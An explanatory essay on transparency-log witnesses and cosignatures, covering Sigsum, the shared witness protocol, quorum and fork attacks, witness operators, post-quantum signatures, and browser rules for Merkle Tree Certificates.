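Meiklejohn and colleagues simulated their protocol on a single workstation, delaying every message by 100 milliseconds to imitate servers around the world. They tried three settings. In the one they called "aggressive", many logs with different uses share a few witnesses. Another represents logs of messaging users' keys, and the third represents Certificate Transparency, with its ten clients representing browser makers.

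| | Aggressive | Messaging keys | Certificates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Clients | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10 |
| Witnesses (dishonest) | 25 (6) | 97 (12) | 25 (3) |
| Minimum uptime | 90% | 85% | 99% |
| Quorum | 16 | 55 | 15 |
| Time for a quorum to accept a new checkpoint | 3.06 s | 0.30 s | 0.48 s |
| Recent checkpoints a client requests per log | 16 | 10 | 4 |
| Data the client receives for one log | 65 kB | 145 kB | 17 kB |

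The table gives the smallest number of checkpoints with which a client found a new valid checkpoint for half of the logs after one request. Each request took about 0.2 seconds in every setting, nearly all of it network delay. Making or checking a consistency proof took about 6 microseconds, signing took 90 and checking a signature took 184. The proofs were quick partly because each witness kept a short summary of the log so far and needed new hashes only for the latest entries, at most 30 of them.

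The aggressive setting was slow because the log often failed to reach 16 witnesses on the first attempt and had to repeat the request. Its witnesses were online more of the time than those in the messaging setting, but clients had more trouble finding a quorum because there were fewer honest witnesses. Meiklejohn and colleagues concluded that having more witnesses helps when they are often offline.

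More witnesses also mean more data, since each one sends 176 bytes for every checkpoint. The paper gives 16.63 kB for a messaging client that requests six checkpoints, which looks like a mistake because it gives the same figure for an aggressive client that requests four. By the paper's formula, 97 witnesses with 85 per cent uptime would send the messaging client about 87 kB. That is a lot for a phone to download repeatedly. A log can avoid most of this download by collecting the cosignatures itself and sending the client only a quorum of them.

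### When monitors don't count cosignatures

The rule 2Q > N + F assumes that monitors demand as many cosignatures as clients. If monitors demand M instead, the attacker needs Q + M to be at most N + F. A monitor that demands no cosignatures leaves the client with no protection, even if the client demands all 15. The log shows the false history to every witness, and they all sign it, even if none is corrupt, because it extends the last checkpoint they saw. The log shows the monitor a clean history that no witness has signed.

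In the December 2025 manual for version 0.13.1 of its own monitoring program, Sigsum (2025) warns that the program is unfinished, doesn't verify cosignatures and keeps no record between runs. florolf's *sigmon*, an independent monitor for the same logs, does check that each checkpoint meets the user's quorum and extends the previous one.

Monitors can also be stricter than clients. Dahlberg replied to Möller's example that the quorum of eight was a rule for users, and that a monitor given the same rule should behave differently. If the monitor raised an alarm whenever any of the 15 cosignatures was missing from its view, the attacker would need eight corrupt witnesses instead of one. Such a monitor would raise many false alarms, but these wouldn't delay anybody's release. If it tolerated three absences instead, the attacker would need cosignatures from the three absent witnesses and from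 five corrupt ones. Möller (2024) argues in *What verification info should a sigsum submitter publish?* that monitors must know the rule that users apply, partly because a witness that disappears from the monitor's view might be signing another history.

The *Transparency Log Witness Protocol* still has an unfinished section on how monitors should get more cosignatures than clients do. The log could collect the extra cosignatures in the background, or monitors could ask the witnesses directly, which would give the witnesses more work.

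A monitor that counts cosignatures correctly can still be shown an outdated log. Sigsum's *checkpoint timestamp continued* (2021) describes a log that gives the monitor only old checkpoints, all genuine and fully cosigned, while clients receive a newer one with a malicious entry. All the checkpoints belong to one history, so the quorum rule doesn't detect the attack and nobody can later prove misbehaviour. The proposed remedy was a timestamp that witnesses check roughly, so that a monitor can tell when its checkpoint is too old. Witnesses now add the time to each cosignature, but this helps only if the monitor checks it.

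### When the list of witnesses changes

Meiklejohn and colleagues proved that a log cannot show different histories to a client and a monitor that use the same witnesses. If the two trust entirely separate witnesses, the proof doesn't apply, and the log can show each group of witnesses its own history without anybody noticing, as Möller observed in 2022.

Replacing only some of the witnesses weakens the protection too. Suppose the quorum is 10 out of 15 and a publisher replaces five witnesses. Monitors adopt the new list, but some clients still have the old one. If the five dropped witnesses are still running, the log can show the false history to them and to five of the ten that remain, which gives old clients their ten cosignatures. It shows the clean history to the five new witnesses and the other five that remain, which satisfies the monitors. This attack needed five corrupt witnesses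 before the change and now needs none. A monitor can restore the protection by checking its view against every list that clients still use.

The 2020 paper left changes to the witness list for future research. It noted that Certificate Transparency's existing logs could act as witnesses for one another, in which case the list would rarely change and all clients would get it from the same source.

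Deleting a closed witness from the list causes a different problem, which mchack-work describes in *Handle historical Sigsum policies*. Buyers of the TKey, a USB security device, can check a stored proof that their device is genuine. If that proof relies on a closed witness that the checking program no longer recognises, a genuine device fails the check.

According to Rudberg, Sigsum gives each list and quorum a name, such as sigsum-generic-2025-1, and never changes the contents. A new set of witnesses gets a new name, so a proof that passed once will keep passing under the old one. However, this also keeps old keys valid. Someone who later stole the log's key and a quorum of retired witnesses' keys could sign a false history and backdate it. Möller advises users who write their own rule to consider running their own monitor as well.

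### Witnesses that forget

The quorum rule also assumes that an honest witness keeps a record of the last checkpoint it signed. A witness that restarts from an old backup may unknowingly sign a conflicting history, and it then counts as dishonest in the quorum calculation.

A witness can also lose track of the latest checkpoint it signed without any hardware failure. The *Transparency Log Witness Protocol* describes how this can happen when two requests arrive at almost the same time. Suppose the witness last signed at size 90, and the log sends it checkpoints for sizes 100 and 105, each with a valid proof from 90. The witness checks both before recording either. It then records and signs 105, followed by 100. Its recorded size is now 100, so it would accept a checkpoint for size 105 whose last five entries differ from the ones it already signed. A malicious log could send the two requests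 together on purpose. The protocol therefore requires the witness to check the old size and save the new checkpoint as one uninterrupted step, and to save before it replies.

### What a single cosignature means

The first time a witness signs for a log, it has no earlier checkpoint to compare against. Under the protocol, it treats the old size as zero, accepts an empty proof and signs whatever tree the log presents.

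In *Meaning of a single cosignature?* (November 2022), Möller asked what a client can learn from one cosignature. Dahlberg (2022) answered that it means "From my local vantage point, the log's state is append-only", which is trivially true the first time a witness signs. He added that it rules out only a split view that the log has shown to this witness. Möller replied that a client can learn something about the log from two cosignatures by the same witness, because everything in the smaller tree must still be in the larger one. But a client usually sees only one and must assume that it is the witness's first.

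Möller concluded that a cosignature is valuable for what it prevents later, and described it as evidence that the log has published the entry in a way that is "hard to 'un-publish'", because the witness would refuse to sign a later tree without that entry. This is enough for the quorum rule, because even a new witness can honestly support only one of two histories after it cosigns.

A witness's first signature doesn't verify what the log did before the witness arrived. If a log replaced all its witnesses at once, it could remove a false entry that clients had accepted a year earlier and get the new witnesses to sign the altered history. Only somebody who had kept an old checkpoint could show that the entry had ever been there. Replacing witnesses a few at a time makes this harder, because the ones that remain would refuse to sign the altered history.

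## Sigsum and the shared witness protocol, 2019 to 2026

Sigsum is a transparency log that its developers built around witnesses from the start. It began at Mullvad, a Swedish VPN company, which announced a project in 2019 to let outsiders check what software its servers run at startup. The first design recorded that software in a Certificate Transparency log. Rasmus Dahlberg suggested a separate log, according to Sigsum's *History*, and began designing one with Mullvad's Fredrik Strömberg in October 2020. Linus Nordberg joined them in January 2021. The log launched in October 2021 as a separate project that Mullvad funded but did not govern.

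Dahlberg and Nordberg had both worked on gossip, Dahlberg on routers that collect checkpoints and Nordberg on the IETF draft that expired. In Sigsum, the signed file instead comes with the cosignatures, so a user's device never has to exchange checkpoints with anyone.

The name Sigsum joins "signed" and "checksum", and a Sigsum log holds little else. On a poster about the design, Möller lists the fields of each entry as a 32-byte checksum, a 32-byte hash of the signer's public key and a 64-byte signature. A million entries therefore take 128 megabytes, which a monitor can store on a laptop.

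### What the attacker may control

Sigsum's developers assume that the attacker has the publisher's signing key and the log's key, and controls the log, the servers that distribute the publisher's software, and a few of the witnesses. They justify these assumptions in the first design document by citing the FBI's 2016 demand to Apple, the 2020 attack that put the attackers' code in SolarWinds' software updates, and the break-in at DigiCert's log.

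The system counts as secure if a monitor can discover every signed checksum that a user's device would accept. This requires a collision-resistant hash function, unforgeable signatures, and few enough dishonest witnesses. If all three conditions hold, an attacker can still stop the service or attack users, but not without being noticed.

Sigsum therefore doesn't stop a malicious update. In *Sigsum detecting rogue signatures through transparency*, a 2025 talk at the open-source conference FOSDEM, Möller called this a bit counterintuitive. Someone in the audience asked how the log helps when an attacker forces a publisher to sign, since the attacker will force the publisher to log the signature too. Möller answered that the entry will then become visible. The victim still installs the update, however. An attacker who needs secrecy has a reason not to try, but one who needs only a few hours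 on the victim's machine may not mind being discovered the next day.

### One update, from signing to installation

To log a new version of a program, the publisher's software hashes the file, hashes the result again to get the checksum, and signs the checksum. It sends the log the first hash, the signature and the public key, but not the file. The log computes the second hash itself, so a submitter can't choose the checksum's bytes to write something offensive or illegal into a permanent public list.

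A public log also needs protection from spam, so it limits how much each internet domain can submit. The publisher puts a second, less valuable key in its domain's public DNS records and uses that key to show the log which domain it controls.

After the log has added the entry and signed a new checkpoint, it collects cosignatures. The publisher's software queries the log repeatedly until it has an inclusion proof and enough cosignatures, which takes around 10 seconds on the test log in Sigsum's *Getting started*. It saves them in a small text file, the proof of logging, which the publisher distributes with the program.

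Möller's poster shows a proof for the last entry in a log of 5,057. With two cosignatures, such a proof takes about 1.3 kilobytes:

| Contents | Bytes of text |
|---|---|
| Format version and hash of the log's public key | 79 |
| Hash of the publisher's public key, and the publisher's signature | 199 |
| Checkpoint: log size, root hash and the log's signature | 224 |
| Two cosignatures, each with the time and a hash of the witness's key | 434 |
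| Position of the entry and five hashes for the inclusion proof | 391 |

The text format uses two characters for each byte of a hash or signature, which roughly doubles the size of a proof. In a log of a million entries, a proof with nine cosignatures would take about 4 kilobytes.

The proof contains neither the checksum nor the publisher's public key. The user's device computes the checksum from the file it received and must already have the key. The log also omits the key and stores only its hash, so that nobody starts to trust an unfamiliar key they found there.

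According to the December 2025 manual for Sigsum's tools, the device accepts the file if one of the publisher's known keys signed the checksum, a log that the user trusts signed the checkpoint, enough trusted witnesses cosigned the checkpoint, and the hashes lead from the entry to the root. These checks don't need a network connection.

A thief with the publisher's key can't skip the log, because the device would reject a file without a proof. If the thief logs the signature, the publisher's monitor finds an entry under the publisher's key that matches no release. The file-encryption tool age works this way. According to its *SIGSUM.md*, the project offers proofs for its prebuilt programs from version 1.2.0 on, so that people can hold it accountable for each one. Möller mentioned an early monitor that compares the log's entries with age's public release page.

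### The policy file

The device learns which logs and witnesses to trust from a policy file. An invented example, with shortened keys, looks like this:

```
log 7c1e...40d2 (address of the log)
witness north 91ab...6f03
witness south 2d58...b7c9
witness east  e604...18aa
group two-of-three 2 north south east
quorum two-of-three
```

The first line identifies a log by its public key and gives its address, which publishers and monitors use to contact the log. A device that only checks proofs ignores the address. The next three lines name the witnesses and give their keys, and the last two set the quorum. A real policy would need a stricter quorum to protect against one corrupt witness.

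A policy can list several logs, and a proof from any of them is enough. The submission tool tries them in random order, so one broken log doesn't hold up a release. However, monitors have to read every log on the list.

Anyone who can change the policy file can defeat the system by listing their own witnesses. Sigsum's threat model assumes the attacker controls the distribution servers, so the policy has to reach users by another route, which is easy to get wrong. Rudberg describes how the release announcement for version 2.6 of inetutils, a set of network programs, told users to download the policy from GNU's website. An attacker who controlled that website could have swapped the policy. The named policies that now come with Sigsum's tools avoid this download, but users then depend on getting genuine copies of the tools.

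### One protocol for many logs

In Sigsum's first design, witnesses polled every log for a new checkpoint at least once a minute and rejected any more than five minutes old. A publisher might have to wait five to ten minutes for a proof. Witnesses also had to keep polling logs that had no new entries.

Google's engineers were also developing witnesses, and a witness is far more useful if it can serve everyone's logs. In his talk *Modern Transparency Logs*, Valsorda, the cryptographic engineer who wrote the encryption tool age, called the witness network the "part of a transparency system you can’t build alone". Sigsum and Google now share a witness protocol published by C2SP, a project where cryptographic engineers maintain common specifications.

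Under the *Transparency Log Witness Protocol*, a log with a new checkpoint sends it to each witness, along with the size of the last checkpoint that witness cosigned and a consistency proof from that size. Because the log initiates contact, a witness does no work for a log that hasn't changed and can serve a great many logs that rarely change.

The witness runs these checks:

| Check | Error code if it fails |
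|---|---|
| The witness serves a log of this name | 404 |
| A key that the witness trusts for this log signed the checkpoint | 403 |
| The old size is not larger than the new one | 400 |
| The old size is the size that the witness last cosigned | 409, with the correct size |
| The consistency proof is valid | 422 |
| If the two sizes are equal, so are the roots | 409 |

If the checkpoint passes, the witness saves it as the latest one for that log, then returns a cosignature with the current time. A log that has lost track of the size a witness last signed can send an old size of zero and read the correct size in the error reply.

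### When the log tries to fork

In the five-entry log from the first section, the witness has cosigned the public root, H(R, p), and the operator now wants it to cosign the victim's root, H(R, v). Both roots are for a log of size 5.

If the operator gives the old size as 5, the witness compares the two roots, finds that they differ and refuses. If the operator gives 4, it can supply a valid consistency proof, because both histories share their first four entries, but the witness has recorded size 5 and replies with that number instead of a cosignature. An old size of zero gets the same reply. The operator could add a sixth entry to the victim's list so that the sizes fit, but it would then need a proof that a list with V in fifth place extends one with P there, which would require a hash collision.

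Honest operators would also benefit when a witness refuses to cosign a checkpoint. In 2017, Venafi's replacement server started from an old backup. A witness that had cosigned the log's latest checkpoint would have refused the smaller one that followed. If clients and monitors had ignored checkpoints without cosignatures, the mistake would not have affected anyone outside Venafi.

A witness that refuses a request may keep it as possible proof of misbehaviour, but the protocol doesn't require it to do so or to tell anyone. An operator could therefore try a fork, fail, and carry on with the public history without the attempt being reported.

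Witnesses authenticate requests only by checking the log's signature on the checkpoint, so a thief with the log's key can ask for cosignatures without access to the log's servers. If a quorum cosigns a forged extension containing a false entry, those witnesses record it and then refuse the real log's next checkpoint because it doesn't extend the forged one. The thief has tricked the victim's device into accepting one false proof, and the log's operator learns of the theft when it next tries to publish.

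### Why the witness saves first

A witness must save the new checkpoint before it replies, even though the log has to wait for the disk write. Suppose it instead sends its cosignature on H(R, p) first, and the power fails before it records size 5. When it restarts, its record is still at size 4. The operator then sends H(R, v) with the valid proof from size 4, and the witness cosigns that too, so an honest witness has supported both histories, as a corrupt one would.

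A crash after the witness saves size 5 but before it replies does no harm. The log tries again with old size 4, learns that the witness is already at 5, and repeats the request with 5 as both the old and the new size. The roots match, so the witness cosigns.

### What a cosigned checkpoint looks like

A cosigned checkpoint is the ordinary checkpoint with extra signature lines. With the hashes and signatures replaced by descriptions, one for the five-entry log could read:

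```
example.org/updates
5
(root hash, 44 characters)

— example.org/updates (signature of the log)
— north.example/w1 (cosignature)
— south.example/w1 (cosignature)
```

Each signature line gives the signer's name and a string that begins with a four-byte key identifier. In a cosignature, the identifier is followed by an eight-byte timestamp and then the signature. With Ed25519, Sigsum's signature scheme, the cosignature string is 76 bytes, encoded as 104 characters.

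The witness signs a fixed header, the time, and the three lines about the log. The header prevents anyone from passing off a cosignature as another kind of signature, and the log's name prevents anyone from reusing it for another log. On the Sigsum mailing list, Möller suggested thinking of a cosignature as a signature on the log's entries, with the root hash as an implementation detail.

*Transparency Log Checkpoints* requires clients to ignore signatures from keys they don't know. One checkpoint can therefore carry cosignatures for clients with different policies, and an attacker gains nothing by adding signatures from invented witnesses. A log can also change its key gradually by signing with both the old and new keys for a while.

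Logs may add extra lines below the root hash, but the specification advises against it because monitors can't audit them. A log could show different people different lines below the same valid root. In the older format, a witness signs these lines without vouching for them, while in the newer format it doesn't sign them.

An inclusion proof and a checkpoint with enough cosignatures can be checked together offline, for any kind of log. Valsorda called this bundle a "spicy signature". The Go library *proof* (2026) stores it as the entry's position, the inclusion proof's hashes, the checkpoint and an optional field for application-specific data.

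### Objections to the design

Witnesses have very little to do, which makes it easier to find people willing to run them. They store one checkpoint per log and never read the entries. A witness doesn't need a public internet address, since a relay called a bastion can pass the logs' requests to it.

The drawback is that a witness can vouch only for hashes. When somebody at the FOSDEM talk asked how a witness knows whether a release is legitimate, Möller answered that it doesn't. A witness also can't tell whether the log will show its entries to anyone. An operator could log a false checksum, collect cosignatures from honest witnesses, and then return an error whenever a monitor asks for that entry. A monitor with the new checkpoint would know that an entry was missing, but it couldn't read the entry or distinguish the attack from an outage. *Transparency Log Cosignatures* leaves room for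 a remedy, in which a witness also attests that it has copied the log up to the size it signed. Copying a Sigsum log takes little storage, but copying the certificate logs would take terabytes.

The same audience raised a more basic objection, asking why a project couldn't simply require several people to sign each release. Möller accepted that trusting several witnesses is somewhat similar, but pointed out that a log makes all the signatures visible. I think the better reason for using a log with witnesses is that extra signers would have to judge each release, while witnesses can be strangers who know nothing about the software. Several signers can also make the same mistake, or obey the same court order, without anyone else seeing what they signed.

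Unlike Certificate Transparency logs, Sigsum's logs don't issue promises to include an entry later. The publisher gets nothing until the entry is in the tree, and the user's device checks that it is there, so a log can't carry out an omission attack by promising to include an entry and then leaving it out. But the publisher has to wait, and can't release anything while the log or too many witnesses are down. Sigsum's first design document rules out instant certificate issuance for this reason.

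In a February 2024 exchange on the Sigsum mailing list, Hayden Blauzvern wanted to keep the delay near one second. Blauzvern is a maintainer of Sigstore, a signing service for open-source software, and assumed that a ten-second delay would break existing Sigstore clients because they would give up before it ended. The reply was that nobody had worked out whether the delay could be cut from ten seconds to three.

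Sigsum allows only one signature scheme, Ed25519, and one hash function, SHA-256. Its developers argued that a choice of algorithms makes the formats more complicated and less secure. Fixed algorithms leave less code to get wrong, and an attacker can't steer software to the weakest option. But if Ed25519 is broken, Sigsum has to replace the keys, the proofs and every program that checks them.

The C2SP formats are more flexible. A client stores each witness's name, public key and signature type together, so the sender of a checkpoint can't choose the algorithm for a given key. A witness can still add a second key of a new type, and older clients will skip signatures made with that key.

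### Signatures that a quantum computer can't forge

A large enough quantum computer could solve the elliptic-curve problem that Ed25519 depends on and work out a witness's secret key from its public key. Nobody has built such a machine, but Google has set 2029 as its target for switching to new signatures, and Cloudflare and Let's Encrypt have made similar commitments, according to *TrustFabric and Post-Quantum*, a post by Google's transparency team on Transparency.dev.

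An attacker who could forge a log's signature with a quantum computer could frame an honest log by producing a conflicting checkpoint. If the attacker could also forge witnesses' cosignatures, they could give a victim a false history with a full quorum, without contacting any witness. Quantum computers help far less in finding hash collisions, so inclusion and consistency proofs can stay as they are.

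In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly disclosed that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They didn't name an algorithm, but said the weaknesses don't affect the US government's post-quantum standards.

ML-DSA, the main post-quantum standard for signatures, comes in several sizes, and logs use the smallest, ML-DSA-44. It is still much bigger than Ed25519:

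| | Ed25519 (bytes) | ML-DSA-44 (bytes) |
|---|---|---|
| One signature | 64 | 2,420 |
| Nine cosignatures | 576 | 21,780 |
| One public key | 32 | 1,312 |
| Public keys of 15 witnesses | 480 | 19,680 |
| Inclusion proof in a log of a million entries | 640 | 640 |

An extra 21 kilobytes hardly matters for a software update of many megabytes, but it matters a great deal for a website, which sends its certificate whenever a browser opens a new connection. Even without witnesses, a certificate contains the authority's signature, at least two promises from logs and the site's public key. With ML-DSA-44 these would take at least 8,572 bytes.

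The proposed solution for the web, called Merkle Tree Certificates, uses cosigned checkpoints to avoid sending most signatures. Each certificate authority keeps its own log and issues a certificate by adding an entry to it. Cosigners check that the log only grows. Browsers fetch important checkpoints and their large signatures in advance, so a website has to send only its details and an inclusion proof. A browser without a recent checkpoint needs a longer certificate that includes the signatures. Google's team planned to finish its first software for these logs by late 2026.

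Sigstore has used the change to simplify. In the 2026 talk *Simplicity through Transparency*, Blauzvern presented a new design that reduces what a user needs for verification to a signed checkpoint, and a new entry format that avoids storing the large signatures.

Witnesses have begun moving to ML-DSA signatures too. Google's log software, Tessera, accepts ML-DSA keys, and its test witnesses return ML-DSA-44 cosignatures. Some logs publish checkpoints with these cosignatures. The new cosignature format also includes the witness's name in the signed message and lets a cosigner sign a section of the log instead of the whole tree. Sigsum had not switched by version 0.14.1 of its tools, whose instructions still describe Ed25519 as the only signature scheme.

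The delay matters for old proofs as well as new ones, because a Sigsum proof has no expiry date. Once somebody can forge Ed25519 signatures, they can make a backdated proof for a false release, including the cosignatures, and a device that still accepts an old policy would treat it as valid. Logs could protect their existing entries by getting ML-DSA cosignatures on a checkpoint before such forgery is possible. Publishers could then fetch new inclusion proofs linking their old releases to that checkpoint, and clients could stop accepting proofs that rely on Ed25519.

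## Who runs witnesses, 2023 to 2026

Witnesses have little to do, but few organisations run one. Google has supplied most of the machines and much of the software.

### OmniWitness and the fifteen devices

OmniWitness is a witness program from TrustFabric, the Google team that maintains the company's Certificate Transparency logs. transparency.dev describes the people who ran it as the first significant witness network. The program tracked Go's checksum database (which records the hashes of published Go code), the Sigsum and Sigstore logs, Android Binary Transparency (which covers Android system images), LVFS (which delivers firmware to Linux computers), and the log of firmware for Google's own witness hardware.

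A volunteer could start OmniWitness with a single command, giving it a secret key and a file for storing checkpoints. Transparency.dev's instructions also describe a fuller setup, in which the witness publishes its cosigned checkpoints through shared GitHub repositories called distributors. For that, the volunteer had to give the program GitHub credentials, and the witness's key had to be added to the distributors' configuration. It was difficult to get each new log and software version to every participant, and TrustFabric wanted a more predictable way to do so.

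In response, the team built ArmoredWitness, a small device that a custodian plugs in and leaves running. Its hardware and software are open source. A program fixed in the chip at manufacture, the mask ROM, checks the next piece of software before starting it, and each piece then checks the next, up to the witness program. Anyone can compile the published source code and confirm that the result matches the released firmware exactly. Google also records the firmware in a transparency log, so each new release is publicly visible.

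Google gave 15 of these devices to custodians it trusted. In *What 2025 Holds for Certificate Transparency*, Transparency.dev described them as the first sustainable, operational witness network that could serve many kinds of log.

### Why fifteen custodians count as one witness

Because the devices are spread out, a power cut or a burglary affects one witness instead of fifteen, and a local court can seize only the devices within its reach. A custodian who loses confidence in Google can also unplug the device. But the custodian doesn't control what it signs, because Google writes the firmware that determines this.

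Möller explained the problem to Simon Josefsson, a software maintainer who was preparing a Sigsum policy that required cosignatures from three of five ArmoredWitness devices. Josefsson had doubts about naming Google in the policy because it looked like advertising. Möller replied that users should know about Google's role, since the policy was useful only to people willing to trust Google to some extent. He acknowledged that people could debate whether Google "operates" the devices, but said it chose the people who held them and controlled their software updates.

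The team behind the devices agrees. On transparency.dev, it counts TrustFabric as the single "reputational unit" behind the network and says the system needs more such units.

The firmware log might not stop a government from forcing Google to ship one hostile update to all 15 devices, but it would make the update harder to hide. Until the devices are compromised, they won't cosign two conflicting histories of their own firmware log, so an attacker can't easily keep the bad release off the public list. Somebody would still have to notice it in time. Rebuilding the firmware reveals a release that doesn't match its source code, but if the backdoor is in the source code, someone has to find it by reading the code carefully.

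### One list for logs and witnesses

The Witness Network removes most of the upkeep that was a problem for OmniWitness. It publishes shared lists of logs, and a log's operator applies once, through the network's website, to have the log added. Each participating witness downloads the lists automatically and begins to serve any new logs. *The Navigli Staging Witness* says that Geomys' witness does this every 15 minutes. IPng Networks, a small Swiss network operator, updates its testing witness every 3 minutes and its staging witness every 17.

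The network groups logs by how seriously their operators take them and by how much traffic they generate. Two staging lists are named for their limits, one allowing 4,000 logs and 10 requests a second in total, the other 40,000 logs and 100 requests a second. Both limits average one request per log every 400 seconds. That is enough for a publisher that releases software once a week, but a busy log that signs a new checkpoint every few seconds would use as many requests as a hundred average logs.

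Three operators have published the status of their witnesses in some detail. A testing witness may disappear without notice, a staging witness is a trial run for production, and a production witness is one clients can depend on.

| Organisation | Country | Testing | Staging | Production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, April 2026 | United States | Little Garden | Ring any bells? | In preparation |
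| IPng Networks, November 2026 | Switzerland | kladje | krabbel | paraaf, under construction |
| Geomys | Not stated | None | Navigli | None |

The Google row comes from a Transparency.dev page that lists the TrustFabric team's own witnesses but not the 15 devices. Seven months later, IPng Networks still had no launch date for its production witness.

Including the devices, there are 20 witnesses but only three organisations. Three is a minimum, since Sigsum's users can choose witnesses outside this group. Quorums work only if fewer than a third of the witnesses are dishonest. With three organisations, a single corrupt one can help to fork the log or, if clients require all three cosignatures, block it by withholding its own. Tolerating one corrupt organisation requires at least four in total, and tolerating two requires at least seven.

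### What running one involves

Capacity isn't the obstacle. IPng Networks limits its staging witness to 100 requests a second but tested it at 600, with 50,000 logs.

Running a witness reliably costs more because it takes staff. Google monitors its staging witness, but failures don't page anyone, and it invites anyone who wants guaranteed service to get in touch. Geomys also monitors its witness without paging anyone, and warns that the witness, which runs the newest development version of the software, is fairly likely to hit bugs. IPng Networks also runs its witnesses on a best-effort basis, but promises to support them until December 21, 2029. It plans to change their keys every year, so clients would have to update their policies at least that often.

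The operators publish their capacity and plans but no uptime record, so it is unclear how often a quorum would fail. Geomys' *Witness Uptime Monitoring* describes a service that checks whether a witness is up by repeatedly sending it the same checkpoint, for a test log with one entry, and looking for a fresh, valid cosignature in reply. Geomys suggests raising an alarm only when checks from several locations have all failed for more than 15 minutes. The service doesn't test whether the witness rejects forks, so a broken witness that signed everything would pass.

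A production log is much more work to run than a witness. Möller told Josefsson that it needs two machines and a rehearsed way of switching between them, and that Sigsum protects its own log's key with several hardware modules and physical safes. He used "production" to mean that the operator planned to keep the service running for two years, with outages of a few days at most. He thought anyone who could do this would do more good at that point by running a witness than by running a second Sigsum log.

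### What the witnesses have in common

IPng Networks runs OmniWitness, and Google runs a version of it built for Google Cloud. Geomys has its own witness, which is part of Sunlight, the log software that Valsorda designed. So the three organisations depend on two families of code, and a bug in OmniWitness could make two of the three sign something they shouldn't. Ecosyste.ms' *Torchwood* lists another independent program, litewitness, in Valsorda's collection of log tools.

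A bug in shared software has already forced one of these operators to retire a log. IPng Networks runs its certificate logs on two programs, Sunlight and Google's TesseraCT, and had to retire the log halloumi2026h2 because of a TesseraCT bug. A crash or a damaged log is visible, but a bug that let a witness sign two conflicting checkpoints could go unnoticed until somebody exploited it.

Google's cloud witnesses also store their keys in Google's Secret Manager, so an attacker with enough access to Google Cloud might get them without touching TrustFabric's code. Geomys runs its staging witness in the same process as its staging logs, on the same machine as its production certificate logs. The witness key is an ordinary file on an encrypted disk that staff unlock by hand when the machine starts. This setup is reasonable for testing, but it would poorly protect a client that trusted Geomys for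 both the log and the witness, since one break-in could yield both keys.

Witnesses also depend on the shared list, though this is less dangerous. Whoever controls the list could drop a log, and witnesses that follow the list would stop cosigning that log's checkpoints. But control of the list alone wouldn't let them make an honest witness sign a fork, because the witness keeps its own record of the last checkpoint and clients still require the log's signature. However, if a witness deleted its record when a log left the list, someone who controlled both the list and the log's key could remove the log, add it back, and present a different history as new.

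### The clients that insist

A cosignature protects only users whose software rejects checkpoints without one. Sigsum's tools do this, so cosignatures protect people who use those tools to check a download of the encryption tool age.

Most users of the other logs that OmniWitness followed benefited much less. Go's standard tool, designed in 2019, checks the checksum database's signature and compares each new checkpoint with the last one it saved on that computer. It doesn't look for cosignatures, so a witness that cosigns the database's checkpoints helps researchers looking for a fork but not programmers using the tool. At Sigstore, the delay that worried Blauzvern was another obstacle.

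These clients partly explain the shortage of production witnesses. Operators have little reason to staff a witness around the clock if a failure would inconvenience only a few software publishers, and clients have little reason to require cosignatures from services whose operators call them tests. Browser makers can now break this deadlock by refusing certificates that lack cosignatures.

### When the certificate authority runs the log

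In Merkle Tree Certificates, the design that browsers have chosen for the post-quantum web, each certificate authority runs its own log, a role that Certificate Transparency had kept separate. An attacker who takes over an authority therefore also controls its log, and has everything needed to add a false entry to a version of the log hidden from the public. The design relies on outsiders to prevent this.

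Issuing a certificate takes four steps:

1. The authority confirms that the applicant controls the site's name, and appends an entry with the site's name and public key to its log.
2. It signs the root of a tree that contains the entry. The signature states that the authority issued every entry in that tree.
3. Another organisation, called a mirror, copies the new entries, checks that they extend what it copied before, and adds its cosignature.
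4. The site receives the entry, an inclusion proof and the signatures, and presents them to browsers.

Unlike a Sigsum witness, a mirror keeps the entries and serves them to monitors, so they stay readable if the authority withholds them.

The result is a standalone certificate, which is longer and works immediately. The short kind, which has no signatures, is called landmark-relative, after the checkpoints ("landmarks") that browsers fetch in advance. A site can get one a couple of hours later, according to Ristić's *Get Ready for Seven-Day Certificates* (2026).

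### What Chrome and Apple demand

Chrome plans to require two cosignatures on a standalone certificate, one from the issuing authority and one from a mirror. Writing for Chrome's team in *Welcome to mtcs@*, DeBlasio (2026) says that a "distinct entity" must operate the mirror. Chrome will publish a list of the authorities and mirrors it recognises. DeBlasio described the plans as unfinished. A month later, in *Chrome MTC Testing and Validation Trust Store*, his colleague Clements (2026) confirmed the two-cosignature minimum and wrote that Chrome's test certificates would have to meet it too.

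Chrome receives no cosignatures for landmark-relative certificates. Google's servers check that other organisations have mirrored an authority's log before sending its landmarks to browsers, so Chrome users who rely on these certificates trust Google to do this check. They already trust Google to write the browser, so this adds little for an attacker inside Google to exploit, but it means the mirrors can't protect Chrome users from Google.

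Requiring only one outside mirror is a weak quorum rule, because each mirror is a quorum by itself and the quorums don't overlap. Suppose an authority, Alpha, wants to deceive a single user, and Chrome recognises two honest mirrors, North and South. Alpha sends North a history containing a false certificate for the user's bank, and sends South one without it. North cosigns the false history because it extends the one North already had. The user's browser sees cosignatures from Alpha and North and accepts the certificate.

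The user is protected because North also publishes the false certificate. Monitors that read North's copy will find it, but those that read only Alpha's log or South's copy will not. The protection therefore depends on monitors reading every mirror that Chrome recognises, or at least comparing all their checkpoints. Google intends to do some of this itself. Clements says Chrome's monitoring will check that mirrors show consistent, append-only copies and that most of their checkpoints stay within a few minutes of the authority's. These checks would quickly reveal a fork between two honest mirrors.

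Alpha would do better to find a corrupt mirror that cosigns the false history and shows monitors the clean one, which takes two organisations. DeBlasio expects the arrangement to offer transparency similar to today's Certificate Transparency, and by that measure he is right, because two organisations are already enough for an attack. Like Sigsum, the new design does remove the omission attack.

Apple announced its own, stricter rules in September 2026. Ivezic (2026), in *Apple MTC Policy Raises the Bar for Post-Quantum PKI*, reports that Apple will require three cosignatures and limit certificates to seven days. If one cosignature is the authority's own and the other two must come from separate organisations, an attacker needs three corrupt parties instead of two. This depends on how Apple defines "separate", because a second mirror owned by the same company would add a signature without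 adding protection.

Each cosignature makes a certificate larger. With ML-DSA-44, the signatures and key in a standalone certificate that satisfies Chrome take 6,152 bytes. A third cosignature would eliminate the size saving over a conventional certificate with two promises from logs. DeBlasio cites keeping certificates small as a reason for stopping at one mirror. Apple's stricter rule is practical mainly because most connections should eventually use landmark-relative certificates.

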